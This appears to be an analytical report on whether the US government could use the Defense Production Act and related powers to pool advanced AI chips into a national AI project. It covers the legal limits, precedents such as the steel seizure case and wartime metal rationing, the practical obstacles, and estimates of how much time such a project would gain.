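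In October the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Another payment went to a pipeline that would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). The administration said the refinery money would lower fuel prices, but experts were sceptical (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026).

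If "national defence" covers the price of petrol, it can surely cover advanced AI chips. But the energy programme is a weak precedent for redirecting them, because the government was subsidising companies rather than diverting their output from other customers. The sums are also small by AI standards. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, $910 million would pay for a data centre of about 24 megawatts, just over 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

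### Title VII: information and voluntary agreements

Title VII lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. The order also required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power, a basic form of chip tracking. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statutory power remains. A government that planned to pool chips could use it to inventory them before deciding which to claim.

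The same title lets competing companies make agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law, if the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence. Trump made such a finding in June 2026 to address shortages in weapons production, including rocket motors and guidance systems, as reported in Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle could in principle use such an agreement to divide the work of supplying a national project. Nobody could force them to join, so this route would suit Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger better than a compulsory one.

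### An order for 100,000 chips

Suppose the Pentagon places a DO-rated order for 100,000 H100s with a supplier that has already sold its output for the year. At $30,000 each, the order is worth $3 billion. The supplier may not charge the government more than it would for a comparable unrated order, and the government cannot insist on a discount.

The supplier has at most 15 working days to accept or reject the order. It cannot refuse because it has promised the chips to other customers, unless those customers' orders have an equal or higher rating. If it cannot meet the delivery date even after delaying unrated orders, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It may normally refuse if the buyer will not accept its usual terms or wants something it does not supply. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

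Customers with unrated orders would have to wait, most likely cloud companies and the AI developers who rent from them, but not for long. Chips sold in 2025 had the computing power of roughly 13 million H100s, so 100,000 H100s is about three days of worldwide sales. One customer could still face a serious delay if the supplier took all the chips from that customer's order. An order large enough to match the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $52 billion and take up almost seven weeks of worldwide sales at the 2025 rate.

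A cloud company whose chips arrived late because of a government order would find it hard to recover its losses from the supplier. Section 707 of the Act protects anyone who causes harm by complying with an order from liability, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied this protection to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first during the Vietnam War. The court overturned a damages award of about $25 million.

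Suing the government would probably fail too. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract without taking it, and so owed the buyer nothing. A cloud company in the same position would have to bear the cost of the delay.

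The supplier has a better chance in court because the order binds it directly. It could argue that the government had misused the Act, or that the order was for something it did not sell. Because it could face criminal penalties for refusing, it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes grant these within days.

### Chips already in a data centre

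A government order for new chips changes who gets the next delivery. To claim chips that are already running, the government must override the rights of their owner, their user or both. For example, Oracle leases the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from the developer Crusoe and its partners, installs the chips and supplies the computing power to OpenAI. The strength of the government's case there would depend on what it demanded.

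The government could most easily defend a demand for computing time. Oracle already sells it, so the Pentagon could place a rated order for an existing service. Title I gives such an order priority over "any other contract", which seems to include Oracle's contract with OpenAI. But agencies normally use ratings to move a buyer up a queue for goods or services. It is far less certain that they can use them to remove a customer that has built its business around a particular site and has years left on its contract. OpenAI might also argue that it holds something close to a lease on the capacity, and that ending it would be a taking of property.

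Companies that use their own chips have another defence. The regulations normally let a supplier reject a rated order for something it makes or provides only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold in that period. Google rents many of its TPUs to outside customers, so the government could claim a comparable amount of computing time. The government would have a weaker claim to the chips Google reserves for Google DeepMind. The Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal, but a company would then have more reason to challenge the order in court.

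The allocation power might avoid these problems. It covers "facilities", so the government could try to order every large data centre to reserve, say, a third of its capacity for a national project. The owners would keep their chips, and the government would pay for the time it used. This is a respectable argument on the text alone. But judges have become suspicious of sweeping economic powers drawn from vague wording, an approach called the major questions doctrine. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. He adds that Congress clearly intended the DPA to allow some compulsion, so the doctrine would not necessarily defeat a chip order.

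Seizing the chips would be hardest to justify. Title II once authorised requisition, but that power expired in 1953. Congress gave requisition its own title, which suggests that it never meant the allocation power to include it. Some older laws let the government take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory defence order, but Congress wrote them for factories and mines. A president who wanted to seize data centres would do better to ask Congress for a new law.

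### The steel seizure case

A president could claim that the Constitution allows the seizure even without a statute. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

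Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the case. Jackson argued that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has not addressed it, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A rated order for new GPUs belongs in the first group. Seizing a data centre probably belongs in the last, because Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then let it lapse.

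Truman was in a better position than a president would be today because Title II was still in force in 1952, although his lawyers admitted that he had not followed its procedures. A president who seized chips now could not use Title II. The government's best argument would be that the seizure was an allocation under Title I, which would put it in Jackson's first group. The result could therefore depend on whether the government left the chips with their owners.

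### What would the government have to pay?

Even with a clear law, the government would have to pay for any chips it took, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This normally means the market value at the time, which for AI chips falls as newer models appear but can rise in a shortage. As a rough guide to the amount, replacing OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion.

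Borrowing the capacity would be cheaper. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 is a rough guide to a year's rent, though a full year at its December capacity would cost more. The owner might also have a claim for lost business. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over a commercial laundry in Omaha for several years during and after the Second World War. The Supreme Court held that the owners could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. A cloud company whose customers moved to a competitor would rely on that case.

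Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that a seizure commits the country to paying compensation, and that only Congress can raise the money. A lawful and fully compensated seizure would thus need much the same political support as buying the chips, and it would also lead to years of litigation over their value.

### The threat against Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I against a frontier developer in February 2026, in a dispute over a model rather than chips. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the DPA if the company did not give way by that Friday.

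The next day, Rozenshtein distinguished two demands Hegseth might make. The first was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could call this the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could say it offered no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favoured the government. The second demand was for a version of Claude retrained to remove its safety limits, which would look much more like a new product. It would also raise the question of whether the government was violating the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejected.

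The deadline passed without a DPA order. Anthropic kept its restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under a different law while it considered the case. These rulings did not settle what the DPA allows, because the government had not used it.

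An order for computing time would avoid some of the problems Hegseth's threat raised. It would not require anyone to retrain a model or endorse a use of it, so the free speech argument would mostly not apply. But it would harm other customers more than an order for software, which can serve an additional user without being taken from an existing one, as long as there are chips to run it.

Baker, the former judge, observes that the possibility of the government using the DPA can be enough to make a company cooperate. Anthropic, which was defending two principles it had held since it entered the defence market, still did not cooperate. A cloud company might give in more easily if the government only wanted to buy its ordinary service at the ordinary price.

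## Could a government run pooled chips in practice?

A government could probably make a frontier-sized pool of chips work, but a legal right to the hardware would not be enough. It would also need time and help from the companies. The pool would contain several kinds of chip at many sites, paying customers would be using a large part of it, and the people who know how to run it would not be government employees. Money and time can overcome most of these obstacles. Compulsion would help with only a few, and could drive away more customers and staff.

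### Different chips need different software

Researchers write a model's code in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and most of that code can run on any common AI chip. The framework does the heavy arithmetic through short programs called kernels, which engineers tune to the memory and circuits of one kind of chip. Nvidia's GPUs run kernels written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA, and Amazon's Trainium chips use a software kit called Neuron.

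The chips also connect to each other in different ways. Nvidia's recent racks tightly link 72 GPUs, while Google can link more than 9,000 of its latest TPUs. A team that moves a training run from one to the other has to divide the model among the chips differently, retune the kernels, and check that small differences in rounding do not harm the result.

This affects a large share of the pool. Epoch AI estimates that Google's whole fleet has the computing power of about 5 million H100s, and that TPUs provide almost 4 million of that. A project whose engineers knew only CUDA could therefore use about a fifth of Google's computing power. Adding up H100-equivalents also makes a mixed pool look more uniform than it is because, as Epoch AI notes, the unit leaves out how stable each chip's software is.

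Anthropic runs Claude on all three kinds of chip, which shows that a developer can manage the mixture, though not without difficulty. In August 2025, a fault in the TPU compiler occasionally excluded the most probable next word when Claude generated text, and Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to start removing the fault. A national project could hire people with this experience, or reduce the problem by training on one kind of chip and serving users on another.

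A government could order Google to hand over its compiler and documentation, but that would not guarantee that the software worked. Even with official encouragement and Huawei engineers on site, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly failed in 2025 to complete a successful training run for a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

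### Linking scattered sites

In a conventional training run, each group of chips works on its own batch of data. The groups then exchange their calculated corrections to the model's weights and repeat the process. This exchange is fast inside a data centre, but between data centres its speed depends on how much fibre-optic cable connects them.

If a model with a trillion weights is trained across two sites, at two bytes per correction, each site must send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every step. This takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one trillion bits a second. If the calculation takes 20 seconds, the exchange could make each step 80 per cent longer, though engineers can avoid part of this delay by sending some corrections while the chips calculate the rest. A link with ten times the capacity would cut the exchange to 1.6 seconds. Distance adds much less delay, since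 a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five thousandths of a second.

Companies already train single AI models across multiple sites. Google used several data centres for its first Gemini models, and Microsoft has laid dedicated fibre between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. A government could pay for more such links and perhaps compel telecoms companies to lease it unused fibre. But new cable takes time to lay, and the sites most worth linking might belong to competitors who never planned to connect them.

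Better algorithms could reduce the need for cable. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging data with the others. The groups communicated 500 times less than in an ordinary run and produced a model about as good. The models tested were far smaller than frontier models, so the result does not prove that a national project could train its largest model this way.

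Most of the project's work would not need the links between sites. Inference and experiments take up most of a developer's compute, and both divide easily among sites. A scattered pool would therefore be useful from the first week, even if joining enough sites for one giant training run took a year or more.

### Customers would lose capacity

Most of the chips are already in use. If a project took over the half of OpenAI's capacity that served users at the end of 2025, it would gain about 870,000 H100e, and OpenAI would have almost no capacity left to serve its customers. If it took the other half, OpenAI could keep selling its current models but would do little research on new ones.

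The government could compensate the companies, but payment would not restore service to a hospital or a software firm while chips were scarce. Displacing customers would also damage the project's finances. Harris and Harris expect private investors to pay for much of a national project, and those investors put up money because customers pay for the product. The government would have to replace the lost money from the federal budget.

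Cloud companies sell some spare capacity cheaply if they can take it back at short notice. A project could run experiments on this capacity at night, when fewer people use chatbots, and give it back in the morning. This would suit small, interruptible jobs but not a training run that needs the same 100,000 chips for two months.

Taking new chips would do less harm than taking installed ones. If the world's stock grows from about 20 million H100e to between 50 and 60 million during 2026, the year's additions come to 30 to 40 million. A project could match the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025 with 4 to 6 per cent of those additions. But if OpenAI quadrupled its compute over the year, as Epoch AI's illustration assumes, matching it would take about 7 million H100e, roughly a fifth of the additions, and other buyers would certainly notice a loss that large.

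### Keeping the engineers

Large clusters of chips break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Meta kept the run going because its engineers had written software to find the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. A government that seized a cluster would need to keep engineers with these skills, or many of the chips would soon sit idle.

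The US government could not force staff to stay. The Defense Production Act gives the president power over contracts and goods, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. President Truman asked Congress in May 1946 for authority to draft striking railway workers into the army. The House agreed within hours, but the Senate refused, even though the strike had stopped most of the country's trains.

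AI researchers have shown that they can threaten to leave together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him within five days. Some researchers might welcome a national project as a patriotic duty, but others object to military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract.

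The strict vetting that Aschenbrenner wants would slow the project and exclude some talented researchers who wanted to join. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Many of them would wait a long time for a security clearance or never get one.

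High pay would help, but leaving people with their present employers would probably help more. The US government has long done this in nuclear weapons work, where it owns laboratories and factories and contractors employ the staff who run them. A pooled project could keep Google's engineers in charge of Google's chips and ask them to run the government's jobs. The project would then depend on companies it had just forced to give up capacity, so the government would have good reason to negotiate before issuing orders.

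### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest American programme to a state-led AI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It chose its first 278 projects in July 2026 and has more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). If the government spent all $5 billion on data centres, at Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, it would buy about 7 per cent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

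Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, says the national laboratories will adapt existing models with their own data and expertise rather than build leading models independently (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). To hold down costs, he expects the laboratories' scientists to use open models, which anyone can download and adapt, for about three-quarters of the text and data they process with AI.

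Its first new supercomputer, Lux, went live in November 2026, according to Amir (2026), *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. OLCF, the Tennessee computing centre that operates Lux, lists just over 4,000 AMD GPUs that together perform 20 million trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about 10,000 H100e, or 0.2 per cent of Google's stock at the end of 2025. AMD helped pay for the machine, and in return half of its time is for paying users, including AMD, while Genesis gets the other half.

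Lux also arrived late. ORNL, the national laboratory that houses it, had expected it in early 2026. Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The second, Discovery, is due in 2028.

The larger plans are for two systems, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice would have 100,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. A Blackwell GPU is roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Solstice would provide about 240,000 H100e, nearly 5 per cent of what Google had at the end of 2025. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but Lux was the first Genesis machine to open. Argonne's undated page *Next-Generation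 AI Systems* lists both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, found it unclear from the announcement who would pay for Solstice.

The Energy Department does own other large machines. The three biggest, El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier, together have about 146,000 GPUs or similar chips, roughly equivalent to 110,000 H100s in rated 16-bit speed. They were built mainly for simulations, such as modelling nuclear weapons, which need much more precise arithmetic than AI does. The federal nuclear weapons agency has announced that two more systems at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026).

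Genesis has also tried a mild, voluntary form of pooling. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Nvidia will spread its share over five years. The total equals about three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Companies will evidently lend a small part of their capacity for science and for the goodwill of a government that regulates them, but this is little evidence that they would voluntarily give up a third of their capacity.

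### China's network and its orders to buyers

China has tried to connect computing sites across the country. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which began in 2022, directs data centres towards eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and electricity. The aim is to let a company in Shanghai rent computing power in Guizhou or Inner Mongolia. Telecoms firms, cloud companies and local governments own the sites, so the network is closer to a national marketplace than a single pool.

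China has run into some of the obstacles that an American pool would face. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the country's new data centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, and that officials wanted a national service to sell the surplus. Combining Nvidia's chips with Huawei's was difficult because they need different software. Local governments had built data centres quickly, but often in places, or with equipment, that few customers wanted.

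The Chinese government has been more willing to dictate which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel planned purchases.

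Such orders can create demand for Huawei's chips, but companies that obey them have to use slower hardware and new software. Local governments have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, partly because those chips need more power for the same work. So even the Chinese state, which has far more control over its companies than the US government does, has found that it needs to subsidise them as well as give them orders.

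Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even if Beijing could pool all of this compute without losing any to software or distance, it would have less than OpenAI was using.

### Europe's gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. It set aside €20 billion to help finance them and expects private investors to provide much of the rest. By June 2025, groups from 16 countries had expressed interest in hosting them and proposed 60 sites. The gigafactories remain plans in late 2026, so Europe has not yet shown how quickly it can build public compute.

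The machines Europe already has running are much smaller. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Bull, a supercomputer maker that France recently renationalised, won the €387 million contract for the next large machine, LUMI-AI in Finland, as Kelly (2026) reported in September in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*.

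| Programme | Running in late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Lux: just over 4,000 GPUs, about 10,000 H100e | Equinox and Solstice: 110,000 GPUs, about 250,000–275,000 H100e |
| Older US laboratory machines (three largest) | About 146,000 chips, roughly 110,000 H100e | – |
| China's national network | No fleet of its own; all Chinese companies held about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 | Closer links between existing sites |
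| EU | JUPITER: about 24,000 chips, about 24,000 H100e | Four or five gigafactories: 400,000–500,000 chips |
| Google, for comparison | About 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 | – |

If each gigafactory chip matched a Blackwell GPU, five gigafactories would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, a quarter of what Google owned at the end of 2025. Governments know how to commission and run supercomputers, but none of these programmes has operated as many chips as a frontier developer now uses.

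### How the United States rationed metals

The United States faced a much larger allocation problem in the Second World War, and at first it relied on priority ratings. In 1940 the armed forces began to grade their orders from A-1, the most urgent, down to A-10. Every officer wanted his own order filled first, and so many orders were rated A-1 that officials split that grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Then too many orders were rated A-1-a, so in mid-1942 officials added four higher grades, AA-1 to AA-4, and reserved AAA for emergencies.

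New grades could not solve the problem, because a rating determines whose orders are filled first but does not limit how much anyone may order. The army and navy could issue top ratings for more steel than the mills could make. One shipyard might receive plates for ten hulls but no copper for the wiring, while another received copper but no plates, so neither could finish a ship even though both had followed the rules.

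The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of the war economy, then asked manufacturers to apply directly for the metal they needed each quarter. It received thousands of applications, and officials could not tell which were for the most important military programmes. In November 1942 the board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which started in April 1943 and took full effect that July.

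The plan covered steel, copper and aluminium. Each quarter, the army, the navy and other "claimant" agencies told the board how much of each metal their programmes needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity. The agency divided its quantity among its main contractors, who passed part of theirs on to subcontractors. Mills could ship metal only to fill these allotments. An agency that wanted more tanks had to give up something else. Ratings were still used for other goods and to decide the order of deliveries.

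The plan worked much better than ratings alone, but reduced military demand and a growing supply of metal made its fixed quantities much easier to work within. In the autumn of 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan showed that the military's production goals for 1943 were more than the economy could achieve. After a bitter dispute, the armed forces cut them by about $13 billion. New steel and aluminium plants were also starting up.

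### What this means for chips

A rating is enough for one modest order. At the pace of sales expected for 2026, the order for 100,000 H100s described earlier would take up about one day of worldwide supply, so nobody would need a quarterly plan to fit it in. A project that wanted a fifth of the year's supply would need more than a rating, especially if other agencies had top ratings too.

Suppose suppliers can deliver 8 million H100e of chips in a quarter. The national project orders 5 million of them with a DX rating, the Pentagon orders 2 million, and cloud companies use the ratings on their own government contracts to order 4 million more. The DX orders add up to 11 million, so commercial buyers get nothing. Since the orders all have the same rating, suppliers fill those with the earliest delivery dates first, whatever the work is for. The government could add a third grade above DX, but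 the history of A-1-a suggests that it would soon fill up with orders too.

To ration chips by fixed quantities, officials would first have to decide how many each claimant could have and how many to leave for everyone else. The government has a legal precedent, because it revived the Controlled Materials Plan under the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Chips would be easier to ration than steel in one respect, because five American companies own most of them, whereas thousands of factories used steel.

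The comparison fails in other ways. Copper is largely interchangeable whatever its source, but a TPU cannot simply replace an Nvidia GPU. Chips work for years, whereas factories use metal up, so a chip plan would have to cover computing time on installed machines as well as new deliveries. A quota could also go out of date within months when the stock of chips triples in a year. The wartime mills were almost all in the United States, where the board could inspect them and punish false reports.

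High-bandwidth memory may be the industry's closest equivalent to the metals controlled under the wartime plan, because nearly every advanced AI chip needs it. But two of its three main makers are South Korean, so a similar quota on memory would need the South Korean government's agreement as well as a US order.

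## How much faster would a state-led project go?

Pooling America's frontier compute would probably put a national project six to eighteen months ahead of where the leading developer would otherwise be, measured by the size of its largest training run. The project would get this gain only once, when it took over the chips. If it then moved much more slowly than the companies would have, it would lose the gain within a few years.

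*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates that a US project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, then the largest known run, and 10,000 times that used for GPT-4. Berg and Ho assume that the project has political support and that the government starts it, pools companies' chips, and spends as large a share of national income as the country once spent on the atomic bomb or the moon landings. They neither predict nor recommend such a project.

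### From Apollo's budget to a training run

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo programme was about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume that the government spends the Apollo share every year for three years, 80 per cent of it on computing hardware.

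In 2025 a dollar bought enough hardware for 2.2 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations a second, and this is expected to improve by 30 per cent a year. Three years of equal spending would therefore provide 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or about four, times the computing speed of the first year's purchases. All the hardware together would perform 1.7 × 10²² 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit operations. At 40 per cent of that 8-bit speed, it would complete 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

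Berg and Ho's second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. American buyers already held AI hardware worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and if the trend at the time continued, they would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips. Berg and Ho estimate that these chips could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed, the chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to the paper's headline figure.

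The second calculation includes no government money. The two results are similar because companies were already on course to spend as much as the Apollo program cost. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from using nearly all of America's AI chips for a single training run, which no company could do.

Berg and Ho also ask whether one site could get enough electricity. They estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project first claim on it. The government could instead expand the sites at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power from nearby plants. This would take 2 or 3 per cent of Texas's generating capacity, or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. Berg and Ho assume that the Defense Production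 Act would allow the government to requisition this power, although Congress let the Act's requisition title expire in 1953.

Berg and Ho's figure of 7.4 gigawatts is probably much too low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and at that rate 27 million would need about 29 gigawatts. Chips twice as efficient would still need about 15. Berg and Ho allow for chips running at 40 per cent utilisation, but a chip doing 40 per cent of its rated arithmetic still draws most of its full power. The project would almost certainly have to spread its training run over several sites. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100e according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so 27 million would fill 18 data centres of that size.

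Berg and Ho describe their result as about two years ahead of schedule, but this depends on how fast companies' largest training runs would have grown without the project. If those runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029. Epoch AI now estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90 per cent range of four to six. At fivefold growth, the companies would reach that size around the end of 2028, and the project would be only a year ahead.

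The companies may also fall behind that trend. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that 300 megawatts of chips could complete 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos used about that much compute. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, uses the same figure for 2026 and expects the largest runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ only in 2031. On that path, Berg and Ho's project would be more than three years ahead. These are outsiders' estimates from what is known about the hardware, because the developers have not published the size of their runs.

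### A gain that comes only once

Berg and Ho estimate that putting the chips under one organisation would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 or 5 and move the project forward by about a year, even without extra money or electricity.

Suppose the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, and pooling multiplies the leading developer's compute by k all at once. Without pooling, the developer would take T years to grow by the same factor, where gᵀ = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

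time gained = ln(k) / ln(g)

With k = 4.5 and g = 4, this is 1.50 / 1.39, or 1.1 years. The formula assumes the project uses the same share of its compute for its largest run as the developer did.

After the initial jump, the project can grow only by getting new chips, as the companies did before. If it advanced at half their former pace, it would lose half a year of its head start every year, and the head start would be gone after about 2.2 years. At 80 per cent of the former pace, it would last more than five years. Both paces are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a merger would slow the work.

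With current figures the gain is smaller. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers were using 6.1 million H100e, including 1.74 million at OpenAI, the leader. Pooling all five would therefore multiply the leader's compute by about 3.5. With fivefold yearly growth, the project would gain about nine months. If it moved at half pace, it would lose that gain after 1.6 years. If Google DeepMind was instead the leader, with 2.55 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range, the multiple would be 2.8 and the gain about eight months.

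| Case | Multiple from pooling (k) | Yearly growth (g) | Time gained | Gone at half pace after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's figures, 2025 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Five developers, current growth | 3.5 | 5 | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Five developers, low end of growth range | 3.5 | 4 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| All the hyperscalers' chips, current growth | 6.5 | 5 | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
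| Five developers, Nesov's growth for 2028–2031 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a much larger pool gains relatively little extra time. If the government took every chip the five hyperscalers had running, including those that select Instagram ads, it would nearly double the pool but gain less than five more months. It could also move chips from serving customers to research. If the other developers split their chips roughly evenly between the two, as OpenAI does, this would gain about another five months, but it would require shutting down ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

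Pooling gains more time when ordinary growth is slow, and there are two reasons to expect it to slow. The first is that developers have been lengthening their training runs, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier runs have grown 1.4-fold longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worth the wait. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added more chips to compensate.

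The other reason is that frontier developers will run out of chips to take over from other users. Their growth would then slow to the rate at which manufacturers add chips. But if one or two companies had taken most of the supply by then, a government would have less left to pool.

### Larger runs and better models

AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as more compute, so a year's growth in compute alone produces less than a year's progress. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms. If that is right, and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a jump in compute equal to nine months' growth would advance AI by between four and five months. The figure may be higher, because more chips would also allow more experiments, which could improve the algorithms.

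A project this large would also run short of training data. Nesov estimates that a run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would ideally use about 15 times as much data as will be available. Developers can repeat data and build larger models, but the extra compute then improves the models less. A project that reached this size in 2027 would face the shortage four years earlier than Nesov expects the companies to. It could combine the companies' private data, but this would probably not close the gap.

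Developers also have to do some work in sequence, testing a new method in small runs before they risk months of computing on a large one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before taking that risk. Berg and Ho raise the same point as an objection to their own estimate, noting that GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and effort than it expected.

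For example, going from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be a 400-fold increase. If the project's researchers were willing to scale up by at most tenfold at a time, they would need three runs. At 100 days each, the runs alone would take ten months, and the researchers would need more time between them to study the results. A larger pool of compute could shorten each run, but the runs would still have to happen one after another.

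A single project might also choose the wrong method. As Transformer notes, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI's competitors had better algorithms. When five companies try different methods, each can copy what works for the others. Forethought expects that merging the companies would reduce innovation and a central project would be more bureaucratic.

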